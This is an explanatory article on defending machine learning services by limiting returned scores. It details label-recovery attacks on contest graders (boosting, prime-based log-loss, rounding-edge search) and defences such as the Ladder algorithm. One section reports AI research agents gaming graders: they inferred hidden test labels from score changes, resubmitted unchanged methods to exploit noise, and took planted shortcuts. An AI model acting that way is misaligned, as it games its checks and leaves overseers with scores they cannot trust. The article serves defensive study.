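# Limiting the accuracy scores that machine learning services return, as a defence against poisoning and probing

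## What accuracy scores a service returns and how they can be limited

A machine learning model is a program that learns from examples, such as labelled photographs, and then makes predictions about new cases. Companies and research groups run many such models, and tests of models, as online services. These services often return a score that shows how well a submitted model did on a test or estimates how likely a prediction is to be correct. Developers use these scores to improve their work and to decide which predictions to trust, but attackers also use them, choosing each new attempt by how the last one changed the score. An operator can make this harder by returning less precise scores or by withholding them, either always or under set conditions.

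### Aggregate scores and confidence scores

An aggregate score is one number for a whole test set. To compute it, an operator needs a holdout set, which consists of labelled examples not used in training. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) describe the usual practice in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Developers split their data at random, train a model on one part and measure its accuracy on the other. The measurement is fair as long as the model does not depend on the holdout set. Once developers adjust the model in response to its holdout score and test it again, the model does depend on that set, and the new score may overstate its accuracy.

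Contest servers are the most familiar services that return aggregate scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how they work at Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions. The organiser publishes the test items but keeps their labels secret. A contestant uploads predicted labels, the server compares them with the true ones, and a leaderboard ranks each team by its best score. Kaggle also splits the test set, using one part for the public leaderboard during the contest and the other for the final ranking. Hugging Face's *Understanding the leaderboard* describes the same arrangement on another platform, where the server computes both scores for every submission but displays only the public one until the contest ends.

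Three formulas for an aggregate score are common:

- Accuracy, as the software library scikit-learn defines it, is the fraction of predictions that are correct.
- Log-loss applies where contestants submit probabilities. It is the average over the test set of −log p, where p is the probability that the contestant gave to the true label, so lower is better.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is in Google's definition the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one.

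The choice of formula affects how much a score reveals. Whitehill (2017) points out in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* that accuracy depends only on how many labels are right, whereas log-loss also depends on how close each guess came. A contestant who gives the true label a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum before averaging, while one who gives it 0.1 adds 2.30. By varying the probabilities from item to item, a contestant can make each item affect the total differently.

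A confidence score is the probability that a model attaches to a single prediction. Image-labelling services routinely return such scores. A programmer sends a photograph to Amazon's cloud service, and the reply lists the objects in it with a percentage for each. The sample reply in AWS's *DetectLabels* documentation gives a lighthouse 98.4629, a rock 79.2097 and the sea 75.061. A sample from Google Cloud's image service gives the label "Street" a score of 0.87294734. These scores are the model's own estimates, made without a holdout set or any check against true labels, and they may be badly wrong. Unlike an aggregate score, which carries information about the hidden labels, a confidence score carries information about the model and, through it, the data it was trained on.

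### What attackers want from the numbers

The attacker considered here is an outsider who cannot read the model's code, internal parameters or secret labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists the capabilities that attackers may have, two of which are relevant here. Query access lets the attacker send inputs and read the replies, as any customer can, and control over training data lets the attacker add or alter some of the examples from which the model learns. Probing means sending many queries to learn something that the service does not mean to reveal.

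In a contest, an attacker who recovers the hidden test labels by probing can submit a perfect entry without training a model.

An attacker may query a prediction service to build a copy of its model from the answers, which is called model extraction. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) note in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Microsoft's guidance for security reviews, that whoever holds a copy can develop further attacks offline, where the operator sees no suspicious traffic. Membership inference is a narrower attack that aims to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. That alone can be harmful. For example, if a hospital trained the model on its patients' records, finding someone's record in the training data reveals that they were a patient there.

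Evasion means altering an input so that the model misclassifies it. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who misled a sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs. They also distinguish evasion attacks that query the model for confidence scores from those that query it for only the predicted label. An attacker who sees the confidence in "stop sign" drop from 98% to 91% knows that the last alteration helped, even though the label has not changed. If the service returned only the label, the attacker could not tell whether an alteration had helped unless the label changed.

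Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model fails in a way the attacker wants. In an example from Marshall and colleagues, an attacker submits legitimate antivirus software to a malware detector as malware, so that the detector learns to block it. Unlike the other attacks, poisoning doesn't need a returned score, because an attacker can add bad examples to a dataset without seeing their effect. But a score lets the attacker check whether the poisoning is working and adjust how much bad data to add.

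### Forms of score limit

A score limit is any rule that makes a returned score less informative. The table shows what the main kinds of limit would return for a contest entry that labels 8,734 of 10,000 items correctly, and how many different answers each rule could produce.

| Rule | Answer to this entry | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 87.34% | 10,001 |
| Rounding to whole percentages | 87% | 101 |
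| Coarse bands, ten points wide | "80 to 90%" | 10 |
| Cap at 80%, exact below it | "above 80%" | 8,002 |
| Threshold release, whole percentages, previous best 87%, margin one point | 87%, unchanged | 14 |
| Pass/fail at 85% | pass | 2 |
| Removal | nothing | 1 |

Under threshold release, the server returns a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm works this way. The 14 in the table would shrink as the best score rose. Pass/fail release is simpler because the server reports only whether the model's accuracy is at least some chosen value. Dwork and colleagues give this as an example of a safe kind of question to ask of a holdout set.

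A service can apply the same rules to confidence scores. It can return 98% instead of 98.4629%, return "high" instead of a number, or treat all scores above 95% alike. A service that returns only the predicted class has a label-only interface. Security guidance has recommended such limits since at least 2019, when Marshall and colleagues advised returning rounded confidence values, arguing that most legitimate callers do not need several decimal places.

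A limit on scores works as a defence only if callers cannot change it. Amazon's labelling service leaves out labels with a confidence below 55% by default, but the caller can change this threshold to any value from 0 to 100. The setting spares users doubtful labels, but it has no defensive value because an attacker can set it to zero.

Score limits also differ from rate limits, which restrict how often somebody may query the service, though the two are often used together. According to Blum and Hardt, Kaggle relied mainly on restricting resubmission and only to some extent on reducing the precision of scores. A rate limit alone doesn't reduce how much each score reveals. In 2017, Whitehill attacked a contest that allowed five queries a day and recovered all 512 hidden labels within that limit, using fewer than 100 queries.

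Some defences against poisoning use an accuracy threshold during training instead of limiting the scores a service returns. With Reject-on-Negative-Impact, which Marshall and colleagues list among their mitigations, the developer measures how a new training example changes the model's accuracy and discards examples that lower it too much. Only the developer sees this measurement, so the method filters the training data but doesn't change the feedback an attacker gets.

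### Counting bits

Counting the possible answers gives a rough measure of what a score limit achieves. An answer drawn from N possibilities can carry at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question with equally likely outcomes. On a holdout set of 10,000 items, between 0 and 10,000 labels can be correct, so an exact accuracy score has 10,001 possible values and carries at most about 13.3 bits. Rounding to whole percentages reduces this to 101 values and about 6.7 bits, and returning only pass or fail reduces it to 1 bit.

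For log-loss, the number of digits matters more than the size of the test set, because the attacker can choose probabilities that spread the possible scores widely. In *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy*, Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues (2020) count 10^φ distinguishable values for a score with φ significant digits. Each digit the server drops therefore reduces what the attacker can learn per query by up to 3.3 bits. The same is true of confidence scores. A percentage with four decimal places, like the 98.4629 for the lighthouse, can take about a million values, or 20 bits, compared with 6.7 bits for a whole percentage.

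These figures set a minimum number of queries. Suppose that each of the 10,000 items belongs to one of two classes and that the attacker starts with no idea which. The labels then hold 10,000 bits of information. To be certain of recovering them all, the attacker needs at least 753 exact accuracies, 1,502 whole percentages or 10,000 pass/fail answers, whatever the method. At five queries a day, that would take about five months, ten months or five and a half years respectively. The most an attacker can learn in a given period is the number of answers the rate limit allows multiplied by the number of bits the score limit allows in each answer.

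The count is an upper limit on what an attacker can learn, and a crude attack learns far less. An attacker who changes one label per submission and watches whether the accuracy rises or falls gets only one bit from each reply, out of a possible 13.3, and needs about 10,000 queries to learn the whole set. Rounding scores to whole percentages would make this method much less effective, because changing one label in 10,000 moves the score by a hundredth of a percentage point, which would rarely change the rounded figure. An attacker who knew about the rounding could first bring the score to the boundary between two rounded percentages, where changing a single label would change the result.

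When the scores are exact, skilled attackers can get close to the theoretical limit. Their task has the same form as two-colour Mastermind, in which a player guesses a hidden pattern and is told only how many positions are right. *Optimal schemes for combinatorial query problems with integer feedback* (2022) calls that game essentially equivalent to a puzzle about finding counterfeit coins in as few weighings as possible, and shows that the number of guesses needed is within a constant factor of the counting bound. *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries* (2020) describes a scheme for a version of the puzzle in which the weigher may add or subtract each coin's weight. The scheme sorts 6,144 coins in 1,024 weighings, and counting shows that at least 489 are needed. A competent attacker who sees exact accuracies would therefore need perhaps twice the minimum number of queries.

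The number of bits also does not indicate which facts they concern. The cap in the table barely reduces the number of bits, leaving 8,002 possible answers, or 13.0 bits, but a contestant whose entries all score above 80% would get the same reply every time and learn nothing from it.

The number of bits returned limits the chance that a model's measured accuracy is far from its true accuracy. Dwork and colleagues observe that if the answers so far take up k bits in total, the attacker could have seen at most 2^k different sequences of answers, so a given strategy could have led to at most 2^k different models. This holds even for an adaptive attacker, one who chooses each query in light of earlier answers and knows the defence in use. For a single model chosen in advance, the chance that its accuracy on 10,000 random items differs from its true accuracy by more than five percentage points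 is below 4 in 10²², by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. Multiplying that figure by 2^k covers every model the attacker might end up with. After sixty pass/fail answers, nine whole percentages or four exact accuracies, the chance of such an error is still under 1 in 2,000. With a dozen more bits the bound passes 100% and no longer guarantees anything, but an attack would not necessarily succeed.

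That guarantee covers the reliability of the aggregate score but does not protect individual records. Membership inference seeks a single bit of information, whether a record was in the training data, and even a pass/fail answer can carry that much. Dwork and colleagues state formally that short answers do not amount to differential privacy, a mathematical standard that rules out revealing even a few bits about any one person in a dataset.

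A service that removes confidence scores still returns the name of the predicted class, which can carry up to 10 bits of information when there are 1,000 classes. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, prove for image classifiers that access to scores gives an attacker at least as much information as access to labels, because anyone who has the scores can find the label by picking the highest. Removing scores therefore cannot help the attacker, but the proof does not measure how much harder the attack becomes.

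## How exact test scores reveal hidden labels

The simplest way to recover hidden labels from exact accuracy scores is to change one label per submission. The accuracy rises if the new label is right and falls if the old one was.

Suppose five test items have the true labels 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1. The attacker first guesses 0 for every item, then changes one guess per submission and keeps each change that raises the score.

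| Submission | Entry | Accuracy | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 40% | two labels are 0 and three are 1 |
| 2 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 20% | item 1 is 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 60% | item 2 is 1 |
| 4 | 0 1 1 0 0 | 80% | item 3 is 1 |
| 5 | 0 1 1 1 0 | 60% | item 4 is 0 |

Item 5 needs no separate submission. The attacker knows from the first score that three labels are 1 and has found only two of them, so item 5's label must also be 1. In the same way, n two-class labels take n submissions. With three classes, the score may also stay the same when the attacker changes a label. In that case neither the old label nor the new one is right, so the correct label must be the third class.

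Many contests compute the public score from only part of the test set, but this does not stop the attack. In a two-class contest, changing the submitted label of a scored item always changes the score. If the score stays the same, the attacker knows that the item belongs to the part kept for the final ranking.

### The boosting attack

An attacker who only wants a better place on the leaderboard can manage with far fewer than one submission per label. Blum and Hardt describe a method that they call the boosting attack. For a contest with two classes and n scored items, it has four steps:

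1. The attacker generates k entries at random, in effect flipping a coin for every label.
2. The attacker submits all k entries and notes their scores.
3. The attacker keeps the entries that scored at least 50% and discards the rest.
4. For each item, the attacker takes the label that most of the kept entries give it, and submits the result.

A coin-flip entry gets half the labels right on average, but the exact number varies by chance. For n items, the typical deviation is a fraction 1/(2√n) of them, which for 10,000 items is 50 items, or half a percentage point. The attacker keeps the lucky entries, which in this example are right on about 50.4% of the items. One such entry reveals almost nothing, but a majority vote combines the small advantages of many. When k entries vote, the right label's expected lead grows in proportion to k, while the random variation in the vote grows only with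 √k. The majority's advantage over chance is therefore about √k times that of a single entry, or proportional to √(k/n).

Blum and Hardt prove that, after k submissions on a test set of n items, the attacker's final entry beats 50% accuracy by at least a constant times √(k/n), with probability 2/3. When k is much smaller than n, a normal approximation gives a constant of about 0.23. After 1,000 submissions on a test set of 10,000 items, the attacker's accuracy would be about 57%.

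None of this gain carries over to other data, because the attacker has never looked at the items and has only found out which random labels happened to match the scored ones. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 labels, of which the server used 4,000 for the public score. The attack pushed the public score well above its true value, but the same entry did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. The attacker did not need to know which 4,000 counted. When the server reported scores using Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm, the same attack produced only a small bias.

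Teams can produce a milder form of this bias by accident when they tune their models to the leaderboard. Blum and Hardt mention many posts on Kaggle's forums about public scores that turned out higher than the final ones.

### Reading many labels from one log-loss score

With log-loss, an attacker can give each item a different weight and so learn from a single score which labels are right, not only how many. Aggarwal and colleagues proved in 2020 that one sufficiently precise log-loss score reveals every label in a test set of any size.

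*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler version. The attacker assigns a different prime number p to each item and submits p/(p+1) as the probability that its label is 1. For the five items above, the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 give the probabilities 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12.

The probability that this entry gives to an item's true label is p/(p+1) if the label is 1 and 1/(p+1) if it is 0. The product of the five probabilities is a fraction. Its denominator is 3 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 12 = 6,912 whatever the labels are, and its numerator is the product of the primes for the items labelled 1. The log-loss is minus the logarithm of this fraction, divided by five, which is 0.747 here. The attacker reverses the calculation by computing 6,912 × e^(−5 × 0.747), which is 165 to the nearest whole number. The only prime factorisation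 of 165 is 3 × 5 × 11, so items 2, 3 and 5 have the label 1 and the other two have the label 0. The attacker learns all five labels from one log-loss score, whereas this took five accuracy scores.

The precision of a score limits how many labels it can reveal. A set of n two-class items has 2^n possible labellings, and each must give a different score, so 100 labels need about 30 significant digits, but ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16. In simulations with ordinary arithmetic, Aggarwal and colleagues always recovered all the labels from one score for up to 10 items, and never for more than 47.

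An attacker can get round this by recovering the labels in batches. The attacker assigns a probability of 1/2 to every item outside the current batch, so those items add the same known amount to the loss whatever their labels are. With one submission for every five items, this method recovered every label in simulated test sets of up to 10,000 items. It also recovered all 25,000 labels in a dataset of film reviews, using 5,000 submissions and about 53 milliseconds of computing time. The researchers did not try to minimise the number of submissions.

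They also estimate that, with exact scores and b-bit arithmetic, the attack needs on the order of 1 + n·b·2^(−b/4) submissions, but this formula cannot be right. With 64 bits, the attack as they describe it would recover about 3,000 labels per submission. A 64-bit answer has only 2^64 possible values, so it cannot distinguish all the possible labellings of more than 64 items. They prove that the submitted probabilities remain distinguishable, but not that the returned scores do. Their experiments do not depend on the formula.

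Adding noise to a log-loss score protects the labels less than one might expect, because the attacker can submit more extreme probabilities to move the possible scores further apart. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows a bound on the error can in principle recover all the labels from one submission, however large the error. But with n items, the attacker would have to compare 2^n labellings and submit probabilities too extreme for any real computer to represent. In simulations with noise of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, one score was enough to recover all the labels for up to 12, 8 and 6 items respectively. With several submissions, the attack recovered every label at all three noise levels. If the error is at most τ, the number of submissions needed is on the order of n/log n + n/log(b/nτ), so it rises with the noise and the size of the test set.

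Rounding is a kind of bounded error too, and it works better if the server also restricts the probabilities it accepts. Whitehill notes that contest servers often enforce a minimum such as 10⁻¹⁵, which keeps the loss finite and limits how much one item can change it. In a two-class contest with 10,000 items, that minimum lets one item change the average loss by at most 0.0035. To recover several labels from one score, the attacker can give each item twice the effect of the one before. The table shows how many labels this method would recover per submission under different rules.

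| Decimals returned | Probabilities from 10⁻¹⁵ | Probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

On a smaller test set each item has more influence on the average, so the same rules protect it less.

### A perfect score in a real contest

Whitehill used the batch method in his 2017 attack on a Kaggle contest in which teams classified images of the cervix into three categories, to help choose a treatment for women at risk of cancer. He did not train a model or even download the images. In each submission he entered the labels he had already recovered, specially chosen probabilities for a small batch of new images, and 1/3 for each class for all the remaining images. He began with one image at a time to test his code, then moved to batches of four and finally six.

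Six items with three classes have 729 possible labellings. Whitehill searched through about 10,000 random sets of probabilities to find one that gave each labelling a clearly different loss. After each reply, he compared the returned loss with the loss for each of the 729 labellings and took the closest match. He could not find usable probabilities for seven items.

After 98 rounds Whitehill's log-loss was 0.00000, which put him fourth out of 848, tied with several others. For the second stage the organisers enlarged the test set, but the leaderboard still used the original 512 items, so he kept his perfect score for about two more weeks. The final ranking, which decided the $100,000 in prizes, covered the whole set. Three quarters of the items were new, and for these he had entered only a probability of 1/3 for each class, so he fell to 225th. He still finished ahead of more than 600 competitors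 because the final ranking included the items whose labels he had stolen. He recommends judging contestants only on items that the server has never used to compute a returned score.

Whitehill also simulated a contest in which the server scored a fixed, secret subset of 512 out of 2,048 items. If an entry gives every class of every item a probability of 1/3, its log-loss is log 3. The attacker then changes one item's probabilities. If the loss changes, that item is in the subset, and the size of the change gives an estimate of how many items the subset contains. Whitehill then probed four items at a time while varying the number of decimals the server returned. With one decimal, 38.8% of the inferred labels were correct, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The figure rose to 47.8% with two decimals, 59.4% with three, 78.7% with four and 93.6% with five.

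Aggarwal and colleagues suggest scoring only a random subset of the test data, whose size the attacker does not know. Whitehill's simulation shows that this defence is not enough if the subset stays fixed and the server returns scores to five decimal places. They also suggest changing some of the test labels at random before computing any scores. The attacker then recovers the altered labels and cannot be sure that any particular one is true.

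### Recovering labels from AUC

AUC is harder to exploit because it reflects only the fraction of positive–negative pairs that an entry ranks in the right order, but it can still reveal the labels of a very small test set. Whitehill (2015), in *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests*, gives the example of a contestant who submits the probabilities 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 for four items and receives an AUC of 0.75. Exactly three quarters of the pairs can be right only if two items are positive and two are negative. Only one pair is then ranked wrongly, which is possible only if the first and third items are the positive ones.

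On a larger test set, a single AUC score fits far too many labellings to identify the correct one. Whitehill proves that the number of matching labellings grows exponentially with the number of items. By his lower bound, more than 10^35 labellings of 800 items are consistent with an AUC of 0.75.

A contestant with a very good model can still be certain of some labels. Suppose the contestant knows that the test set has 55 positive and 45 negative items, and the AUC is 0.985. Of the 2,475 pairs of one positive and one negative item, only 37 are in the wrong order. If one of the seven lowest-ranked items were positive, it would rank below at least 38 negative items, which is already too many wrong pairs. All seven must therefore be negative, and by the same argument the 17 highest-ranked items must be positive. Whitehill points out that even a small gain could matter, since the top two entries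 in the 2015 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, differed by only 0.0003 in AUC.

An attacker who can submit repeatedly can recover all n labels in at most 2n AUC queries, using a method that Aggarwal and colleagues credit to a later paper by Whitehill, from 2019. They also warn against returning several scores for the same entry. If a contestant submits 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for three items, neither the AUC nor the log-loss alone always identifies the labels, but the two together do, even when reported to only two significant digits.

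### Rounding accuracy scores

When Blum and Hardt wrote their paper, Kaggle rounded scores to the nearest 0.00001. They proved that the boosting attack works when each returned score is within 1/√n of the true score, where n is the number of items in the test set. Rounding to the nearest 0.00001 stays within that limit for test sets of up to ten billion items. For 10,000 items the limit is 0.01, so rounding more finely than to whole percentages does not hinder the attack.

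Even rounding scores to whole percentages has little effect. The table gives normal-approximation estimates of what an attacker can expect after submitting 1,000 random entries on 10,000 items and keeping only those with a displayed score above 50%.

| Rounding step | Random entries displayed above 50% | Accuracy of the final entry |
|---|---|---|
| None | about half | 57% |
| 1 percentage point | 16% | 58% |
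| 2 percentage points | 2.3% | 55% |
| 5 percentage points | 1 in 3.5 million | 50% |

Rounding to whole percentages slightly helps this basic version of the attack, because it filters out entries barely better than chance. A more careful attacker would also use the bad entries, with their labels reversed, and give more weight to the entries with the most extreme scores, reaching about 62% accuracy with exact scores and 61% with whole percentages. With rounding to the nearest two percentage points, the basic attack needs about two and a half times as many entries to reach 57% as it does with exact scores. Rounding to the nearest five points stops it, because the displayed score does not change until an entry reaches 52.5%, and hardly any random entry does.

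An attacker can get round coarser rounding by first finding an edge, a point where the displayed score changes. Suppose the server rounds to whole percentages and displays 60% for one of the attacker's entries and 61% for another. If the attacker turned the first entry into the second by replacing one label at a time, at least one replacement would change the displayed score. To find such a replacement without submitting every step, the attacker submits the entry halfway through the sequence, keeps a half whose two ends have different displayed scores, and repeats. With 10,000 items, this takes about 14 submissions.

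The attacker now has an entry with, say, 6,049 correct labels, and one more would change the displayed score from 60% to 61%. When the attacker changes any other label, the score shows 61% if the new label is right and 60% if it is wrong. The attacker records the result, changes the label back and moves on to the next item. Recovering the labels one at a time therefore takes only about 14 more submissions than it did with exact scores.

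The method also works when scores are rounded to steps of five or ten percentage points, or reported only as pass or fail, if the attacker can produce entries on both sides of a point where the reported result changes. Coarse rounding makes this harder for an attacker who starts from random guesses, but usually doesn't stop one with a reasonable model, who can lower its score by changing some of its answers. Similar searches work against rounded confidence scores.

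Rounding works better against the efficient Mastermind schemes, because they need the exact number of correct labels. An attacker who must use the edge method instead learns only one label per submission, so needs about 10,000 submissions rather than perhaps 1,500. The extra submissions slow the attacker down if there is a daily limit, but without one a program could finish either attack quickly.

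### AI agents that exploit graders

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, can submit entries far more persistently than people. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A remote server scored their results.

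*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a setup that closely resembled a contest. The researchers removed all training and test labels from the agents' working environment. The agents could upload predictions for two-class tasks any number of times, and the server returned a test score, rescaled so that 0 matched the weak model and 1 matched a strong model trained on the true labels. The website Claw Times reports that the agents changed individual answers and worked out the correct labels from the change in the score, as in the five-item example above. Anthropic later confirmed that Claude can cheat by "exfiltrating test labels from a remote API".

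Wen and colleagues found that capping the number of submissions suppressed such cheating only when the cap was as low as about 10 over hundreds of hours of research. Under any practical cap, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks.

In Anthropic's follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the agents uploaded trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test examples. They could therefore no longer change their answer to one item and watch the score. A monitoring model still found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 records of the agents' work. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation in the scoring would raise their result. With normally distributed noise, the best of ten such attempts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Adding noise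 to scores therefore gives agents a new way to cheat unless the operator also controls resubmission.

Agents also exploit graders in ways that don't depend on the score's precision. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measured how often seven agents took improper shortcuts that the researchers had planted in three machine learning tasks. They did so in 57.1% of runs, and individual agents' rates ranged from 20.8% to 76.1%. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that searches tests of AI agents for flaws. It found 219 and exploited them to get near-perfect scores on most of the tests without completing any tasks. Rounding the scores would not have prevented this, because the system exploited faults in the tests and didn't need to learn from small changes in the score.

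## Releasing a score only when it beats the previous best

When a server rounds its scores, an attacker can still move the displayed score back and forth across a rounding boundary as many times as the server accepts entries. Threshold release prevents this because the displayed score can only improve. The best-known rule of this kind is the Ladder algorithm, which Blum and Hardt designed for contest servers in 2015.

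### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt state the rule in terms of loss, which for a classification contest is the fraction of items an entry gets wrong. An accuracy of 87% is a loss of 0.13. The organiser chooses a step size η, and for each contestant the server stores the best loss displayed so far, R, which starts at infinity. When an entry arrives, the server does the following:

1. It computes the entry's loss on the holdout set.
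2. If this loss is below R − η, the server rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and stores the result as the new R.
3. Otherwise it leaves R unchanged.
4. It displays R.

The table follows one contestant through six entries with η = 0.01.

| Entry | Loss on the holdout set | Loss needed for a release | Displayed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3124 | any | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.3052 | below 0.30 | 0.31 |
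| 3 | 0.2987 | below 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.2931 | below 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.3310 | below 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.2874 | below 0.29 | 0.29 |

The contestant sees 0.30 after both the fourth and fifth entries, and cannot tell that one was slightly better than the third and the other much worse. An attacker can still find a point where the displayed score changes and cross it, but only once, because the score then stays the same until the attacker improves by roughly another whole step.

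Blum and Hardt measure the reliability of such a rule by its leaderboard error, which is the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the displayed loss and the true loss of the best model submitted so far. A model's true loss is its expected loss on fresh data from the same source as the holdout set. In symbols, leaderboard error is max_t |min_{i≤t} R_D(f_i) − R_t|, where R_t is the loss displayed after submission t and R_D(f_i) is the true loss of model i. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) presents this idea as the "leaderboard principle", under which a leaderboard has to track only the best model.

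Under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can accurately estimate the loss of more than about n² adaptively chosen models from n holdout items. Blum and Hardt's Ladder avoids this limit, and so can offer a strong guarantee, because it gives no estimate for a model that fails to beat the previous best.

### Counting the possible transcripts

The proof counts transcripts, the sequences of answers that an attacker might receive. The number of possible transcripts limits how many different models a given strategy could produce. The Ladder allows few transcripts because the displayed loss can change only about 1/η times, and a list of the submission number and new value for each change describes the whole transcript. Blum and Hardt show that B = (1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η) bits are enough to describe any transcript of k submissions, so a given strategy can produce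 at most 2^B models.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any of these models has a holdout loss more than ε from its true loss is at most 2^B × 2e^(−2ε²n). If none does, the displayed loss is within ε + η of the true loss.

A smaller step η makes the displayed loss more precise, but it also allows more releases and therefore more transcripts, which increases ε. The two errors balance when η is of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), and the leaderboard error is then of the same order.

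If η is 0.01 and the contestant starts with a displayed error of 0.5, the result of random guessing on two classes, there can be at most 50 later releases. Each takes log₂ k bits for the submission number and log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, for the new value. A transcript therefore carries at most about 830 bits after 1,000 queries and 1,160 bits after 100,000. A server that answered 100,000 queries with pass or fail at a fixed mark could reveal up to 100,000 bits. Recovering the labels of 10,000 two-class items takes 10,000 bits, so an attacker with one account could not get them all from the Ladder even with 100,000 submissions.

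With ordinary score release, an attacker can submit random entries and combine the ones that happen to score well by majority vote. After k submissions on a test set of n examples, this boosting attack produces an error of at least the order of √(k/n). The Ladder's guarantee weakens far more slowly because its error bound depends on log k. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies √k by ten but only doubles log k.

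No rule can reduce the error below the order of √(log k/n), even if the contestant chooses all the models in advance. To prove this, Blum and Hardt consider k models that are equally bad except for one, which is slightly better. If its advantage is smaller than about √(log k/n), some of the bad models will score just as well by chance on n items, and no method can reliably identify the better one.

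### A version that sets its own margin

A fixed step size is hard to choose before a contest begins, so Blum and Hardt also describe a parameter-free version that calculates the margin from the entries. The server keeps the best entry's result on every item and subtracts it from the new entry's result on the same item. It then computes the standard deviation s of these differences and releases the new loss only if it is lower than the previous best by more than s/√n. This comparison is a paired t-test, a standard test for differences between matched measurements, at a significance level of about 0.15. The server rounds released losses to the nearest 1/n.

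The pairing matters because contest entries tend to fail on the same items. Suppose a new entry and the previous best differ in correctness on 400 of 10,000 items. Then s is about 0.2 and the margin is 0.002, so the new entry must get more than 20 additional items right in total. If they differed on only 100 items, more than 10 would be enough.

Blum and Hardt describe the test as mainly heuristic, because the usual t-test assumes that the contestant did not choose the new entry in response to earlier scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) describes an attack on this version. The attacker first labels half the items 1 and half 0, then swaps a 1 with a 0 in each new submission. If both new labels are right, the loss falls by 2/n. The margin is only about 1.4/n, because the two entries differ on just two items, so the server releases the new score. The fixed-step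 Ladder avoids this weakness because its margin does not shrink when two entries are nearly identical.

### Tests against an attack and on a real contest

Blum and Hardt tested the parameter-free version in their simulated contest with 4,000 public labels and averaged five runs. They adapted the boosting attack to the Ladder by keeping only the random entries that had lowered the displayed loss, because the attacker learns nothing useful about the others. The displayed score stayed within the deviation expected from the luckiest of the k random entries. Each release makes the next one less likely by a constant factor, so the attacker collects only about log k useful entries.

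After 1,000 random entries on 4,000 labels, a normal approximation puts the basic boosting attack at about 61% accuracy under ordinary score release and the luckiest single entry at about 52.6%. Blum and Hardt also tried Kaggle's rule with a much coarser rounding of 0.0158, and the Ladder still did better.

They then replayed a real Kaggle contest, Photo Quality Prediction, to see whether the Ladder would distort an honest ranking. The contest had 200 teams and 12,000 test items, 3,600 for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the private one. They could process 1,785 of the 1,830 submissions. Among the top ten, the Ladder only swapped the entries in sixth and eighth place on the private leaderboard and reordered those in fifth, sixth and seventh place on the public one.

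These differences were too small to matter. Blum and Hardt used paired t-tests to compare the top public entry with each of the next nine on the private data. After they corrected for multiple tests, only the eighth and ninth entries differed significantly from the first. The replay tested the Ladder's usefulness more than its protection, because the contestants had hardly overfitted to the public scores. It also could not show how the teams would have behaved with the Ladder's sparser feedback during the contest.

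### A simpler Ladder and a noisy one

Zheng pointed out that the original Ladder uses η twice, once as a margin and once for rounding, and that the rounding alone is enough. His simplified version displays the best score so far, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, so a new score has to beat the displayed one by only η/2. He also improved the guarantee slightly. Because the displayed score only rises, a transcript needs to include only the submission number for each increase of η, not the new value. In the example above, this shortens the transcript from 830 bits to about 500.

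*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) introduces the Shaky Ladder, which adds random noise to the comparison between the new loss and the old one, and separately to any loss it releases. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the leaderboard error is on the order of n^(−0.4), compared with n^(−1/3) for the original Ladder. For n = 10,000 items, these expressions come to 0.025 and 0.046. The proof relies on differential privacy.

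Noise in the scores can reward contestants who resubmit an unchanged entry and hope for a lucky result, as some of Anthropic's research agents did. The Shaky Ladder sets its margin much larger than the noise, so such a resubmission almost never triggers the release of a new score.

Hardt also described an attack on the original Ladder. Random entries soon stop beating the previous best, and the attacker then gets no more feedback. An attacker who already knows the labels of some easy items can keep getting feedback by deliberately getting these items wrong at first and correcting a few more each time, so that every new entry has a good chance of beating the last one. The random guesses on the other items then decide whether the server releases a score. The attack works only until the attacker runs out of easy items, and a larger step size uses them up faster.

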